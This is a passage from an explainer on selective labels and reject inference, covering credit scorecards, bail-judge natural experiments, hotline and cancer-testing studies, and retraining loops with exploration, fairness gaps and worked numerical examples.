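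The bivariate probit did poorly partly because it was a linear model with 65 features, while the scorecard that ignored rejects was a more flexible model with 2,409. With Heckman's two-step correction, the flexible model had an AUC of 0.8034 and a bad rate of 23.8%, almost the same as with no correction.

Ordinary self-learning also left the bad rate unchanged at 23.9%, so the improvement came from the added safeguards. In a simulation run to find out why, labelling every reject made the training data closely resemble the applicant pool, but the best scorecards came from labelling fewer than a tenth of the rejects. Beyond that, errors in the guessed labels outweighed the benefit of the extra applicants.

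### Testing with simulated outcomes for rejects

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate a scorecard's performance by a method they call Bayesian evaluation:

1. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, called the prior, usually from an existing scorecard.
2. Draw a random outcome for each reject using that probability.
3. Calculate AUC, or any other measure, on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and the simulated outcomes of rejects.
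4. Draw new outcomes and repeat until the average result stops changing.

The estimated accuracy depends on the prior. Suppose the model in the earlier example correctly predicts the outcomes of 500 of the 600 accepted applicants, and predicts default for 360 of the 400 rejects and repayment for the other 40. If the lender gives every reject a 50% chance of default, the model will be correct for 200 of them on average, and its estimated accuracy is 70%. The estimate falls to 63.6% with a prior of 30% and rises to 76.4% with a prior of 70%. As with the parcelling factor, the lender cannot tell from its own data which prior is right.

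The method worked well on Monedo's data. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each estimate, measured against the scorecard's actual performance on the random sample.

| Evaluation method | Error in estimated AUC | Error in estimated bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test on accepted applicants only | 0.1234 | 3.6 points |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 0.1277 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 1.3 points |

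An error of 0.12 in AUC is several times larger than the differences between most of the training methods in the previous table. A lender that tested only on accepted applicants could therefore badly misjudge how well its scorecard worked, and reweighting did not solve the problem.

Monedo may have been a favourable case because its approval process was fully automated, so its decisions probably depended on information that was still on file. A scorecard trained on accepted applicants can then give reasonable default probabilities for rejects. At a lender whose officers use private information, a prior based on such a scorecard could be too optimistic about rejects.

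The prior can also be wrong in the same way as the new model. Suppose an old scorecard and a new model both give first-time borrowers a 20% chance of default, but the true rate for these borrowers is 60%. If the lender uses the old scorecard as the prior, about 20% of the first-time borrowers it rejected will default in the simulated outcomes. The new model's prediction will appear correct for these rejects, however many times the lender simulates their outcomes.

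### A simulated lender that learns from its own approvals

The researchers also simulated a lender so that they could see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In each round, 100 people applied, of whom 70 would default. The lender accepted 15, observed whether they repaid, added them to its data and retrained its scorecard. Each simulation ran for 500 rounds, and the researchers ran it 100 times.

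Testing the scorecard on accepted applicants gave an estimated bad rate of about 1.4% among new approvals, while testing it on a representative sample of applicants gave 20.95%. As with Monedo, both figures are averages across approval rates from 20% to 40%, with the safest people in the test approved first.

No scorecard could have achieved the estimated bad rate of 1.4%. Only 30% of the simulated applicants would repay, so if the lender approved 40% of all applicants, at least a quarter of its approvals would be bad. Averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%, even a perfect scorecard would have a bad rate of about 7%. Part of the error comes from treating the safest 20% to 40% of an already selected group as the safest 20% to 40% of all applicants. A lender that knew the overall default rate would have noticed that its estimate was impossible.

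Bayesian evaluation reduced the average error in the estimated bad rate from 20.1 points to 9.3, which is still a large error. Training only on accepted applicants raised the actual bad rate by about six points compared with training on everyone. Bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of that increase.

In these simulations, the lender's scorecard could use every feature that affected its decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues then hid one feature from the scorecard and used it to override some decisions, so outcomes were missing not at random. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate but remained better than testing on accepted applicants. For training, a Heckman model did better than bias-aware self-learning once overrides affected more than about 20% of applications, but did very badly when overrides were few.

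The researchers also distorted the prior, by changing outcomes at random or by shifting all the probabilities up or down. Even heavily distorted priors gave better estimates than ignoring the rejects. This is encouraging, but ignoring the rejects underestimated the bad rate by almost 20 points, so a prior could improve on that and still be too inaccurate for choosing between two similar scorecards.

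### Whether better evaluation is worth more than better training

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders have much more to gain from correcting evaluation than from correcting training. In the version of their paper published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2025, they estimate that correcting training raises the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and correcting evaluation raises it by up to 5.76 (5.67 in the preprint).

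The two gains come from different decisions. For training, the researchers compared the profits from two scorecards at the same acceptance rates. For evaluation, they imagined a lender using its performance estimates to choose an acceptance rate between 10% and 50%, and calculated how much more it would earn with better estimates. A lender that kept the same scorecard and acceptance rate would gain nothing from better evaluation. The gain also disappears if defaults cost the lender almost nothing or almost the whole loan, because every evaluation method then leads to the same acceptance rate.

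The two corrections also overlap, because bias-aware self-learning uses Bayesian evaluation to decide when to stop. Adding this stopping rule reduced the bad rate on Monedo's data from 22.5% to 22.1%, so part of the training gain comes from better evaluation.

The profit estimates are also rough. They combine default rates from Spain with loan sizes and interest rates based on US payday lending. For an average loan of $375 with half the money lost on default, the preprint reports that better evaluation adds $29.27 per loan. That is 7.8% of the amount lent, more than the preprint's own maximum of 5.67%.

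The size of the measurement errors is a stronger reason to correct evaluation than the profits are. In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia (2013) used a nationally representative sample of US credit-bureau records and found that ignoring rejected applicants made default forecasts considerably less accurate but had little effect on how well scores ranked people. They also found that testing scores only on accepted applicants can be misleading.

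Training corrections may help more at other lenders. *Combating Sampling Bias* (2022) describes another self-training method, which labels some of the applicants a lender has rejected. Early results from a deployed model suggest that the method could raise the approval rate by up to 8.8% with a similar default rate. Monedo is only one lender, with an unusually high bad rate and more than 2,000 features per applicant. When Kozodoi and colleagues repeated their tests with fewer features, both of their methods still helped, but the gains were smaller.

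### The cost of a random sample, and of one large enough to compare groups

The preprint's loan figures give a rough idea of what random approvals cost. A lender would earn about $65 on a repaid loan of $375 and lose about $155 on a bad one. If 66% of randomly approved loans were bad, the average loss would be about $80 per loan, or $158,000 for a sample of 1,967. On the same assumptions, loans with the 39% bad rate of Monedo's accepted applicants would also lose money, about $21 each. The assumptions therefore probably don't match Monedo's business, and its real costs could be quite different.

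A lender can reduce the cost of the experiment by combining a small random sample with Bayesian evaluation. If it approved 100 randomly chosen rejects, it could estimate the default rate among all its rejects to within about ten percentage points and adjust a prior that was clearly too high or too low. It could reuse the sample to test later scorecards, as long as its applicants and loan terms had not changed much.

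None of these studies reports accuracy or error rates by protected group, so they cannot show whether the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is larger or smaller among all applicants than among accepted ones. Approving a random sample of applicants makes that comparison possible, including for equal opportunity, because the lender can see which people in the sample repay, including those it would normally reject.

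Monedo's sample might have been too small to compare groups reliably, though. With 1,967 random approvals, a lender can estimate a model's overall accuracy to within about two points. If a minority group made up 10% of the sample, or about 197 people, the margin of error for the model's accuracy on that group would be more than six points. Only about 67 of the 197 would repay if the group had the same bad rate as everyone else. Equal opportunity compares the share of repayers the model would approve in each group, and the margin of error for the minority group's share would be about 11 points. To measure accuracy for that group to within two points, the lender would need about 2,000 random approvals from that group alone.

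## Natural experiments: comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

In many courts, bail cases go to whichever judge is on duty. If chance decides which defendants come before which judge, every judge sees a similar mix of people, including a similar share who would miss a hearing if released. But some judges are stricter than others, so researchers can learn from a lenient judge's records how some kinds of defendants that a strict judge would detain behave when released. Researchers call this a natural experiment. It provides some of the information a lender gets from random approvals, without requiring courts to release anyone for research. The evidence is weaker, though, because even a lenient judge chooses whom to detain.

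### Testing a model on the most lenient judge's cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such data to compare a model with human judges, by a method called contraction:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Choose a lower target release rate, such as a stricter judge's.
3. Rank the defendants the lenient judge released by the model's predicted risk.
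4. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches the target rate.
5. Count the failures among those left and divide by the judge's whole caseload.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 70. To match the strict judge's rate, we remove the 20 people the model ranks riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. Nine of those 20 missed a hearing.

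| | Released | Missed a hearing | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 | 58 |
| Lenient judge's releases after contraction | 70 | 9 | 61 |

The strict judge detained 20 more people than the lenient one and had six fewer missed hearings. Detaining 20 of the lenient judge's releases at random would have prevented four missed hearings on average, so the strict judge did better than chance, and the model did better than the strict judge. The lenient judge had released all 70 of the people left at the end, so their outcomes were known.

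Contraction can't test a release rate above 90% here. It also tests the judge and model together, since the lenient judge has already detained ten people, perhaps for good reasons that aren't in the file. On its own, the model might have released four of those ten and detained four others instead, one of whom missed a hearing. Its 70 releases would then include eight known failures and four unknown outcomes, or eight to 12 failures in total. At worst, the model alone would do no better than the strict judge. The method is therefore most informative about a model when the lenient judge detains few people and the model would have detained most of them too.

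### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to 554,689 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the current charge, criminal record and age. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a hearing.

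The researchers sorted judges into fifths by leniency and compared cases from the same borough and period. The strictest fifth detained an extra 22.3% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and had 30.7% fewer missed hearings. Contraction could match that reduction by detaining an extra 11.2%. If it had detained an extra 22.3%, as the strictest judges did, it would have cut missed hearings by 49.8%.

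They also simulated a policy in which the model replaced the judges. It could reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed hearings. These are the study's best-known figures, but they depend on a stronger assumption than the contraction results. The model would release some people whom judges had detained, and the researchers filled in those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files, which treats the outcomes as missing at random.

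The simulation also covered race, with the jail population held at its actual size:

| Rule for deciding whom to release | Change in missed hearings | Black and Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | – | 88.9% |
| Model, lowest risk first | −24.7% | 90.1% |
| Model, same racial mix in jail as under the judges | −24.6% | 88.9% |
| Model, equal release rates for all groups | −23.0% | 82.0% |

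Equal release rates would raise missed hearings by about 2% compared with the unconstrained model. This trade-off between accuracy and fairness is small, and the judges were so far from the best available trade-off that the model could improve on them in both respects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated a larger increase for Broward County, 9%, but in violent crime rather than missed hearings. If detained defendants were riskier than their files indicate, the true curve for New York could differ from the one in the table.

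A judge may also have other aims. They may detain someone who is likely to attend a hearing but seems likely to hurt a witness, which would be a mistake only if attendance were all that mattered. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that their model also reduced arrests for other crimes, including violent ones. Ashesh Rambachan tested whether any consistent preferences or private information could explain New York judges' choices. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, in Courthouse News, reports that he found at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

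### Exact differences between unknown accuracies

Random assignment also allows an exact comparison of two judges' population accuracy, even though neither accuracy is known. A release counts as a prediction that the defendant will attend, and a detention as a prediction that they won't. In the example, the lenient judge was right about the 72 released people who attended, plus however many of the ten detained would have missed a hearing, so the judge's accuracy is between 72% and 82%. Because assignment was random, the strict judge's 100 defendants include the same number who would attend, between 72 and 82, so the strict judge's accuracy is between 64% and 74%. Both accuracies depend on that same unknown number in the same way, so the lenient judge's is exactly 8 percentage points higher.

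The ranges overlap, but the lenient judge is more accurate by exactly eight points. Call the number who would attend N. The lenient judge wrongly detained N − 72 people and wrongly released 18, while the strict judge wrongly detained N − 58 and wrongly released 12. Subtracting one total from the other removes N. (With only 100 defendants each, chance differences between the caseloads could easily produce a gap this size, so a real study needs many more.)

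By the same calculation, the contracted rule is six points more accurate than the strict judge but two points less accurate than the lenient one. It prevents missed hearings efficiently, but it detains 11 more people who would have attended. Contraction compares rules at a fixed release rate and says nothing about whether that rate is a good one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows how to bring in the costs. If an unnecessary detention costs c times as much as a missed hearing, the difference in cost between two judges is:

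(1 + c) × difference in missed hearings + c × difference in detentions

The lenient judge detains 20 fewer defendants but has six more missed hearings, so the strict judge's policy is better only if c is below about 0.43. D'Amour points out that in lending, the two kinds of error can fall on different people. The lender loses money on a default, but the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

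*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) developed this kind of comparison for a true experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a randomly chosen subset of first hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and eight or so facts about criminal history, with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their rate of wrong decisions did not change.

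The trial had no group of cases that the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only bound how well the score would have done by itself. The bounds were still narrow enough to show that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have reoffended. A large language model also did worse. These results are consistent with the New York study, because Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions. The Dane County results are also interim, and cash bail differs from detention because some people pay it and go home.

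Comparisons like these can narrow the bounds on a model's failure rate by including stricter decision-makers as well as the most lenient. Suppose a model would release 80 of every 100 defendants. A lenient group of judges released 65 of those 80, and ten of the 65 missed a hearing. Based on these records alone, between ten and 25 of the 80 would miss a hearing, because the outcomes for the other 15 are unknown. A stricter group released only 60 of an equivalent 80, but 57 of them attended, compared with 55 for the lenient group. At least 57 of the 80 would therefore attend, so at most 23 would miss a hearing. D'Amour explains that no method can narrow the range further without more assumptions, because nobody knows how many people both groups would have released.

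### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show the average misconduct risk of all defendants. No judge does this, so *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that average by extending the trend from strict judges to lenient ones. It makes separate estimates for white and Black defendants, and defines misconduct as missing a hearing or being rearrested before the case ends.

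For example, suppose judges who release 68% of Black defendants see misconduct among 29.4% of those they release, and judges who release 84% see it among 34.7%. Continuing the straight line for another 16 points gives 40% at a release rate of 100%. If the same method gives 30% for white defendants, a researcher can fill in a table that the court's records leave incomplete:

| Released by the court | White | Black |
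|---|---|---|
| Would not commit misconduct | 63 of 70 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 81 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

The number of people released in each cell comes from the records, and the totals of 70, 30, 60 and 40 come from the extrapolated averages. The release rates of white and Black defendants differ by 13 points overall, and by 10 points among defendants who would behave the same way. Arnold and colleagues call this 10-point gap disparate impact, whatever its cause. The other three points arise because more of the Black defendants in the example would commit misconduct.

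Comparing release rates alone would attribute all 13 points to discrimination. Adjusting for recorded features might not help, because the file may omit something the judge properly considered, and a recorded feature such as past arrests may itself reflect unequal policing.

The New York data cover more than 500,000 cases and more than 250 judges. About 30% of released defendants committed misconduct. One version of the extrapolation puts the average risk at about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. Under those estimates, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 points of a 6.8-point gap in release rates, which is the basis for the paper's main finding that it explains roughly two-thirds of the gap.

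The three economists later applied the method to algorithms. Comparing a model's error rates by race also requires knowing how risk relates to the model's recommendations, which they estimate by repeating the extrapolation among the people the model would release. A machine-learning model trained on New York data, without race as an input, recommended release for white defendants about eight percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They then adjusted the model's inputs to remove racial differences among people who would behave the same way. The resulting algorithms removed the measured discrimination and predicted more accurately than the originals. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, so it does not mean that fairness constraints alone improve predictions. A developer who made the correction and imposed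 a fairness constraint together, but tested only on released defendants, might still have recorded a loss in accuracy.

### When judges differ in more than strictness

The extrapolated average is an estimate about people no judge released, and it could be wrong if the line bends where there is no data, but only within limits. In the example, the judges who release 84% see misconduct from about 29 of every 100 Black defendants they handle, and the 16 they detain could add up to 16 more. The true average is therefore between about 29% and 45%, compared with the estimate of 40%. Disparate impact would account for about 7.5 of the 13 points, instead of ten, if the true average were 45%, and for the whole gap if it were 29%. The shape of the line matters less when the most lenient judges release nearly everyone. Arnold and colleagues tried several shapes and found substantial disparate impact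 with each.

If lenient judges are also worse at spotting risky defendants, misconduct among the people they release will rise faster than leniency alone would cause, and the extrapolation will overestimate average risk. Skill can vary between judges, as long as it does not vary with leniency in a way that biases the extrapolation. In contraction, a lenient judge's skill improves the model's score. If the judge detains exactly the right ten people out of 100, the model selects from a safer group of 90.

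All of these comparisons require the judges to have similar caseloads. Researchers check whether judges in the same court and period see defendants with similar ages, charges and records. A difference would be a warning sign, but similarity in these records doesn't prove that the cases are also similar in ways nobody recorded. Assignment is often random only within a court and shift, so comparing a weekday judge in one borough with a night judge in another would mix differences between the judges with differences between their defendants.

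The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision the researchers are studying. If lenient judges also send reminders or impose supervision, their defendants may attend court more often for that reason. Ben-Michael and colleagues make a similar assumption, which would have failed if a judge in their trial had told an arrestee about the risk score and this had changed the arrestee's behaviour.

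### Cases on which every expert agrees

Random assignment provides no information about defendants whom every judge would detain. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such gaps are typical of selective labels, because the cases experts find easiest are the ones whose outcomes are never observed. A model has to extrapolate to these unlabeled cases, as it does when a lender applies a strict cut-off.

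Their remedy is to use the experts' agreement as a label. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they add the case to the training data and label it with the outcome the experts evidently expected. They can then reweight the other cases if those outcomes are missing at random.

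They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data contained 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each. The researchers could see outcomes only for the calls that staff chose to investigate. The outcome was whether authorities removed the child from home within two years. Adding the expert labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, partly because staff were rarely near-unanimous about dismissing a call.

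The researchers then altered the data so that staff correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls predicted poorly for the dismissed ones, and adding the expert labels fixed this. Testing on investigated calls alone would not have revealed the problem. But because the researchers had set up the data so that the experts were right, the test shows only that a model can learn from experts' agreement when they are correct. It doesn't show how often experts who agree are correct.

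Experts can agree on a decision without being sure of the outcome, so the remedy can fail in the same way as labelling every rejected loan applicant as bad. The remedy is safer for hotline calls that staff dismiss because the risk is close to zero. If the experts share a prejudice, such as one against a neighbourhood, using their agreement as a label introduces label bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues left that problem to later work. They also suggest a more cautious use, comparing the two models on cases where the experts agree. If the outcome model predicts high risk for calls that staff almost always dismiss, either the staff or the model must be wrong, and someone can investigate which.

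### Using a known disease rate for untested patients

Doctors know a test's result only for the patients they chose to test, but public-health statistics may show how common the disease is overall. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use such statistics to predict breast cancer among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with cancer.

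On those figures alone, the share of all the women who have cancer could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. National statistics suggest it is about 2%. Tested women account for 1.5 points of that, which leaves about 0.5 points for the 49% who had no test, so the average risk among untested women is roughly 1%. Courts have no national statistic on how detained defendants would have behaved, so Arnold and colleagues use their extrapolation in its place.

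The average does not show which untested women are at risk. To estimate this, Balachandar and colleagues model each woman's risk as a combination of recorded features and an unrecorded component, such as symptoms a doctor noticed. The chance of a test rises with risk but can also depend directly on some features, such as age or ethnicity. They add an expertise constraint, under which certain other features affect testing only through risk. A woman's height, for instance, may be related to her cancer risk, but doctors should have no separate reason to test taller women. In simulations, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and closer to the truth. The simulated data came from the same model that the researchers then fitted, so the results do not show what happens when the model is wrong.

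When the model was fitted to the real data without the known disease rate, its estimates of cancer risk first rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence. British screening invitations start at 50, so younger women who get tested are unusually likely to have a reason for it, and they appear to be at higher risk than most women their age. Adding the disease rate corrected the trend because it ruled out estimates in which many of the untested younger women had cancer.

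Some untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check.

| Women in the study | Cancer rate, lowest-risk fifth | Cancer rate, highest-risk fifth | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1.8% | 6.0% | 0.63 |
| Untested, with a later visit | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.63 is modest but close to that of established breast-cancer models. The model therefore ranks untested women about as well as tested ones, at least among those who came back. Women who came back may differ from those who did not. The later diagnoses cannot confirm the 1% average because they come from a different period, when the women were older.

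The fitted model can also show where testing does not match risk. Women with a high genetic risk had fewer tests than their predicted risk would justify, perhaps because their doctors had no genetic results. The estimates suggested that Black and Asian women were also tested too little for their risk, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. If doctors test one group less at the same level of risk, a model that treats untested women as healthy will underestimate that group's cancer rate.

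## Simulations of repeated decisions and retraining

Most of the studies so far examine a single round of decisions. A real lender retrains its model on loans that the previous model approved, so a mistake about whom to reject also affects the next model's training data. Researchers can simulate this process by taking people whose outcomes are known, hiding the outcomes of those the model rejects, and scoring each round on the full set of outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender this way.

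Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, use a simple version:

1. Draw a random sample from a dataset of past borrowers as the lender's first customers, and train a model on them.
2. Draw another random sample from the remaining people as new applicants.
3. Approve the applicants the model expects to repay, and add them and their outcomes to the customer data.
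4. Hide the other applicants' outcomes, retrain the model, and return to step 2.

They compare this model with an oracle, a model that learns from every outcome.

### How a rejected group can stay unlabelled

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans each year, including 100 recent immigrants, 70% of whom would repay. The lender has made only ten loans to immigrants so far, and four of those borrowers repaid. It approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 50%, so it rejects all 100 immigrants.

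| Applicants | Number | Model is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Others, approved | 700 | 630 |
| Others, rejected | 200 | 140 |
| Recent immigrants, rejected | 100 | 30 |

The lender measures 90% accuracy on its approved loans, while population accuracy is 80%. When it retrains, it has 700 new outcomes for other borrowers and none for immigrants, so its estimate for immigrants is still 40%. The next year it rejects all immigrants again, and its measured accuracy is still 90%.

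If the model were instead too optimistic about immigrants, the lender would approve them, see the defaults and lower its estimate. The errors that persist are therefore those that lead the lender to reject applicants.

Small groups are especially vulnerable to an unlucky start. If the true repayment rate is 70%, the chance that four or fewer of ten borrowers repay is about 5%, but the chance that 40 or fewer of 100 repay is almost zero. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes how a model that overestimates one group's risk then collects less information about that group, which can preserve the bias or make it worse.

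The lender could improve its estimate by exploring, which means approving some people it would otherwise reject to learn whether they repay. If it approved five immigrants at random each year, it would have ten more outcomes after two years. On average, seven of those borrowers would repay and three would default. The lender's estimate would then be 11 out of 20, or 55%, and it would start approving the group.

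### How accuracy can rise while recall collapses

Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants without making extra loans. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested several such techniques in a retraining cycle, using three loan datasets and two machine-learning methods. They found that a model's accuracy could improve while its recall, the share of defaulters it correctly rejects, collapsed.

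Both can happen at once because most applicants repay. Suppose the same 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would default, test an earlier and a later model:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters rejected | 100 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Repayers approved | 680 of 800 | 790 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Recall | 50% | 10% |

The later model makes 80 more mistakes about defaulters and 110 fewer about repayers, so it is more accurate. But it barely screens anyone, and approving everybody would be right 80% of the time. It is also worse for the lender if a bad loan costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a wrongly refused one.

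Reject inference could cause this drift if it labels too many rejects as good. In the earlier risk-band example, the hard cut-off counted all 100 rejects as repayers. A model retrained on such labels would predict that similar applicants will repay, and would approve more of them.

Accuracy can reveal little about defaulters even without retraining. In the 2025 paper, one model had an accuracy of 81% on data from Taiwan, where about 78% of customers did not default, but it caught only 35% of defaulters. The 2025 simulations did not use reject inference, and Scarone and Baeza-Yates reported a different pattern over time, in which accuracy fell slightly while recall and precision rose. A lender therefore can't rely on any one trend as a warning sign.

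The remedy in the 2026 paper is to approve a fraction of rejected applicants and observe whether they repay. Accuracy was highest without this exploration, even though exploration improved the model's ability to screen out defaulters. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2% to 5% was enough to diagnose how severe the problem was, at almost no cost. But a small lender that approved 3% of 1,000 rejected applicants would see 30 outcomes, and could estimate the rejects' default rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

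### Disparity among accepted people and among everyone

A retraining loop can also hide unfairness. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the people who would repay in one group and 10% in another. If it checks equal opportunity only among the people it has just approved, it will find no gap, because every repayer in that set has been approved. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the true disparity. This is a more extreme problem than residual unfairness, which arises when a lender tests a new model on people an older policy accepted.

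They propose training a second model, a label predictor, to fill in the rejected applicants' outcomes. The lender then calculates the gap between groups using real labels for accepted people and predicted ones for the rest. For a gap in repayment rates, the result is:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε is the predicted repayment rate among the rejected applicants minus their true rate. Suppose the predictor overestimates repayment by five percentage points among rejected applicants in both groups. If the lender rejects 20% of one group and 60% of the other, the errors add one point to the first group's estimated repayment rate and three to the second's. The measured gap between the groups is then off by two points, even though the predictor's error among rejected applicants is the same in both.

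The true gap stays within five points if the measured gap and the error term each stay within 2.5 points. The lender can't observe the error among rejects, so it estimates that error from people it accepted under any earlier version of its policy, giving more weight to those who resemble the current rejects. The estimate becomes more reliable as data accumulate and as the policy separates accepted and rejected people less sharply. The lender can therefore meet the condition by improving its predictor or by rejecting fewer people in the group it knows least about.

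This requires that everyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. It also requires decisions to depend only on recorded features and group membership, so that outcomes are missing at random. The published proof also has a gap because it bounds the predictor's error only from above. It covers a predictor that is too optimistic about rejected people but not one that is too pessimistic. A matching lower bound would fix this.

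Valdrighi and colleagues built these conditions into a reinforcement-learning method called SELLF, which learns a lending policy by trial and error. They tested it in a simulation based on FICO credit scores. A borrower's score rose by one step after repayment and fell by one after default. The lender gained 0.2 from a repaid loan and lost 0.8 on a default, so a loan was worthwhile only if the chance of repayment was above 80%.

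| Method | Gap in approval of repayers | Reward (starting from 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three other methods that see only accepted people's outcomes | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness method that sees everyone's outcomes | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, but with some certain rejections | 5 points | 1,326 |

The three methods in the second row leave the gap almost as large as before, which is the only reason they appear to avoid a trade-off. SELLF nearly closes the gap but gains 246 instead of 625, about 60% less. In this simulation, the trade-off between reward and fairness is large, but it is hard to see when methods rely on accepted people's labels. SELLF earned more than the method with full information. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute this to SELLF accepting more people, including riskier ones.

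The effects were smaller in other simulations. In one based on the COMPAS data, SELLF reduced the accuracy gap between groups from nine points to five, with almost no loss of reward. In one based on a Brazilian school exam, it reduced the gap in pass rates from 15 points to 12, and no method reached the five-point target. More exploration did not always make decisions fairer. In the lending simulation, the strongest exploration setting made SELLF accept too many people and produced the largest accuracy gap of any setting tested.

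### Choosing whom to approve in order to learn

SELLF explores by giving nearly everyone some chance of approval. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, compare more targeted approaches on synthetic loan applicants. Each simulated lender starts with one quarter of complete outcomes and then retrains every quarter. One lender never explores. Three others set aside some loans for applicants who are neither clear acceptances nor clear rejections, and they choose among these applicants differently:

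- at random
- with higher chances for those the model thinks more likely to repay
- at random among those whose estimates are too uncertain to place them clearly above or below the cut-off

A fifth lender doesn't explore. Its model is meant to account for the profit the lender gives up by rejecting people who would have repaid, and the losses the lender avoids by rejecting people who would have defaulted.

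Lee and colleagues conclude that this fifth approach improves fairness with little or no loss of profit, but in their fuller comparison it was consistently the least profitable. Favouring likely repayers was the most profitable in nearly every condition, and more profitable than never exploring. No approach was fairest in every condition. The fifth approach reduced gaps between groups when the recorded outcomes were wrong for one group, but it did worst when an applicant's recorded income was a biased measure of their real income.

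The fifth approach also has a problem in its training formula. Lee and colleagues define the value of a rejection so that rejecting a likely repayer counts against the lender, but their training formula instead credits the lender with the profit it would expect from the people it rejects. If the experiments used that formula, they don't test the idea as described.

Lenders that explore only among uncertain cases can still leave a group unlabelled, because they never test clear rejections. If a model wrongly scores all recent immigrants as clear rejections, none of them will be in the uncertain range. Keswani and colleagues' lender instead gives every type of applicant some chance of approval, and limits its losses by capping the share of approved loans that default. It uses its model for types of applicant it has seen often enough, and explores among the rest.

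Suppose the cap on the default rate is 15%. The lender approves 850 familiar applicants, of whom at most 10%, or 85, will default. It can then approve 50 unfamiliar applicants, because even if all 50 default, the total is 135 out of 900, or exactly 15%. This requires no assumption about how risky the unfamiliar applicants are, but the lender must start with a policy that already meets the cap, and the formal guarantee requires very large numbers of applicants in each round.

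Keswani and colleagues tested the method over 40 rounds, using data on 251,000 Californians. They treated an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repayment. A correct approval earned 200 and a wrong one lost 500.

| Method | Revenue per round (thousands) | Wrong approvals | Racial gap in approval of qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped exploration with fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 6 points |
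| Capped exploration without fairness rules | 71.5 | 15% | 8 points |
| Fairness rule without exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 11 points |
| Earlier method that gives everyone a chance | 44.9 | 12% | 9 points |
| Model trained on complete labels | 75.7 | 14% | 12 points |

Capped exploration earned almost as much as having complete labels would. However, the differences among the top methods are small relative to their standard errors, which are about 12,000 for most of the revenue figures. The ranking also changed on a smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the earlier method earned slightly more than capped exploration with fairness rules (9,700 against 8,800), although 24% of the earlier method's approvals were wrong. A cap protects a lender from a bad round but does not necessarily raise average profit.

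### What the hidden labels leave out

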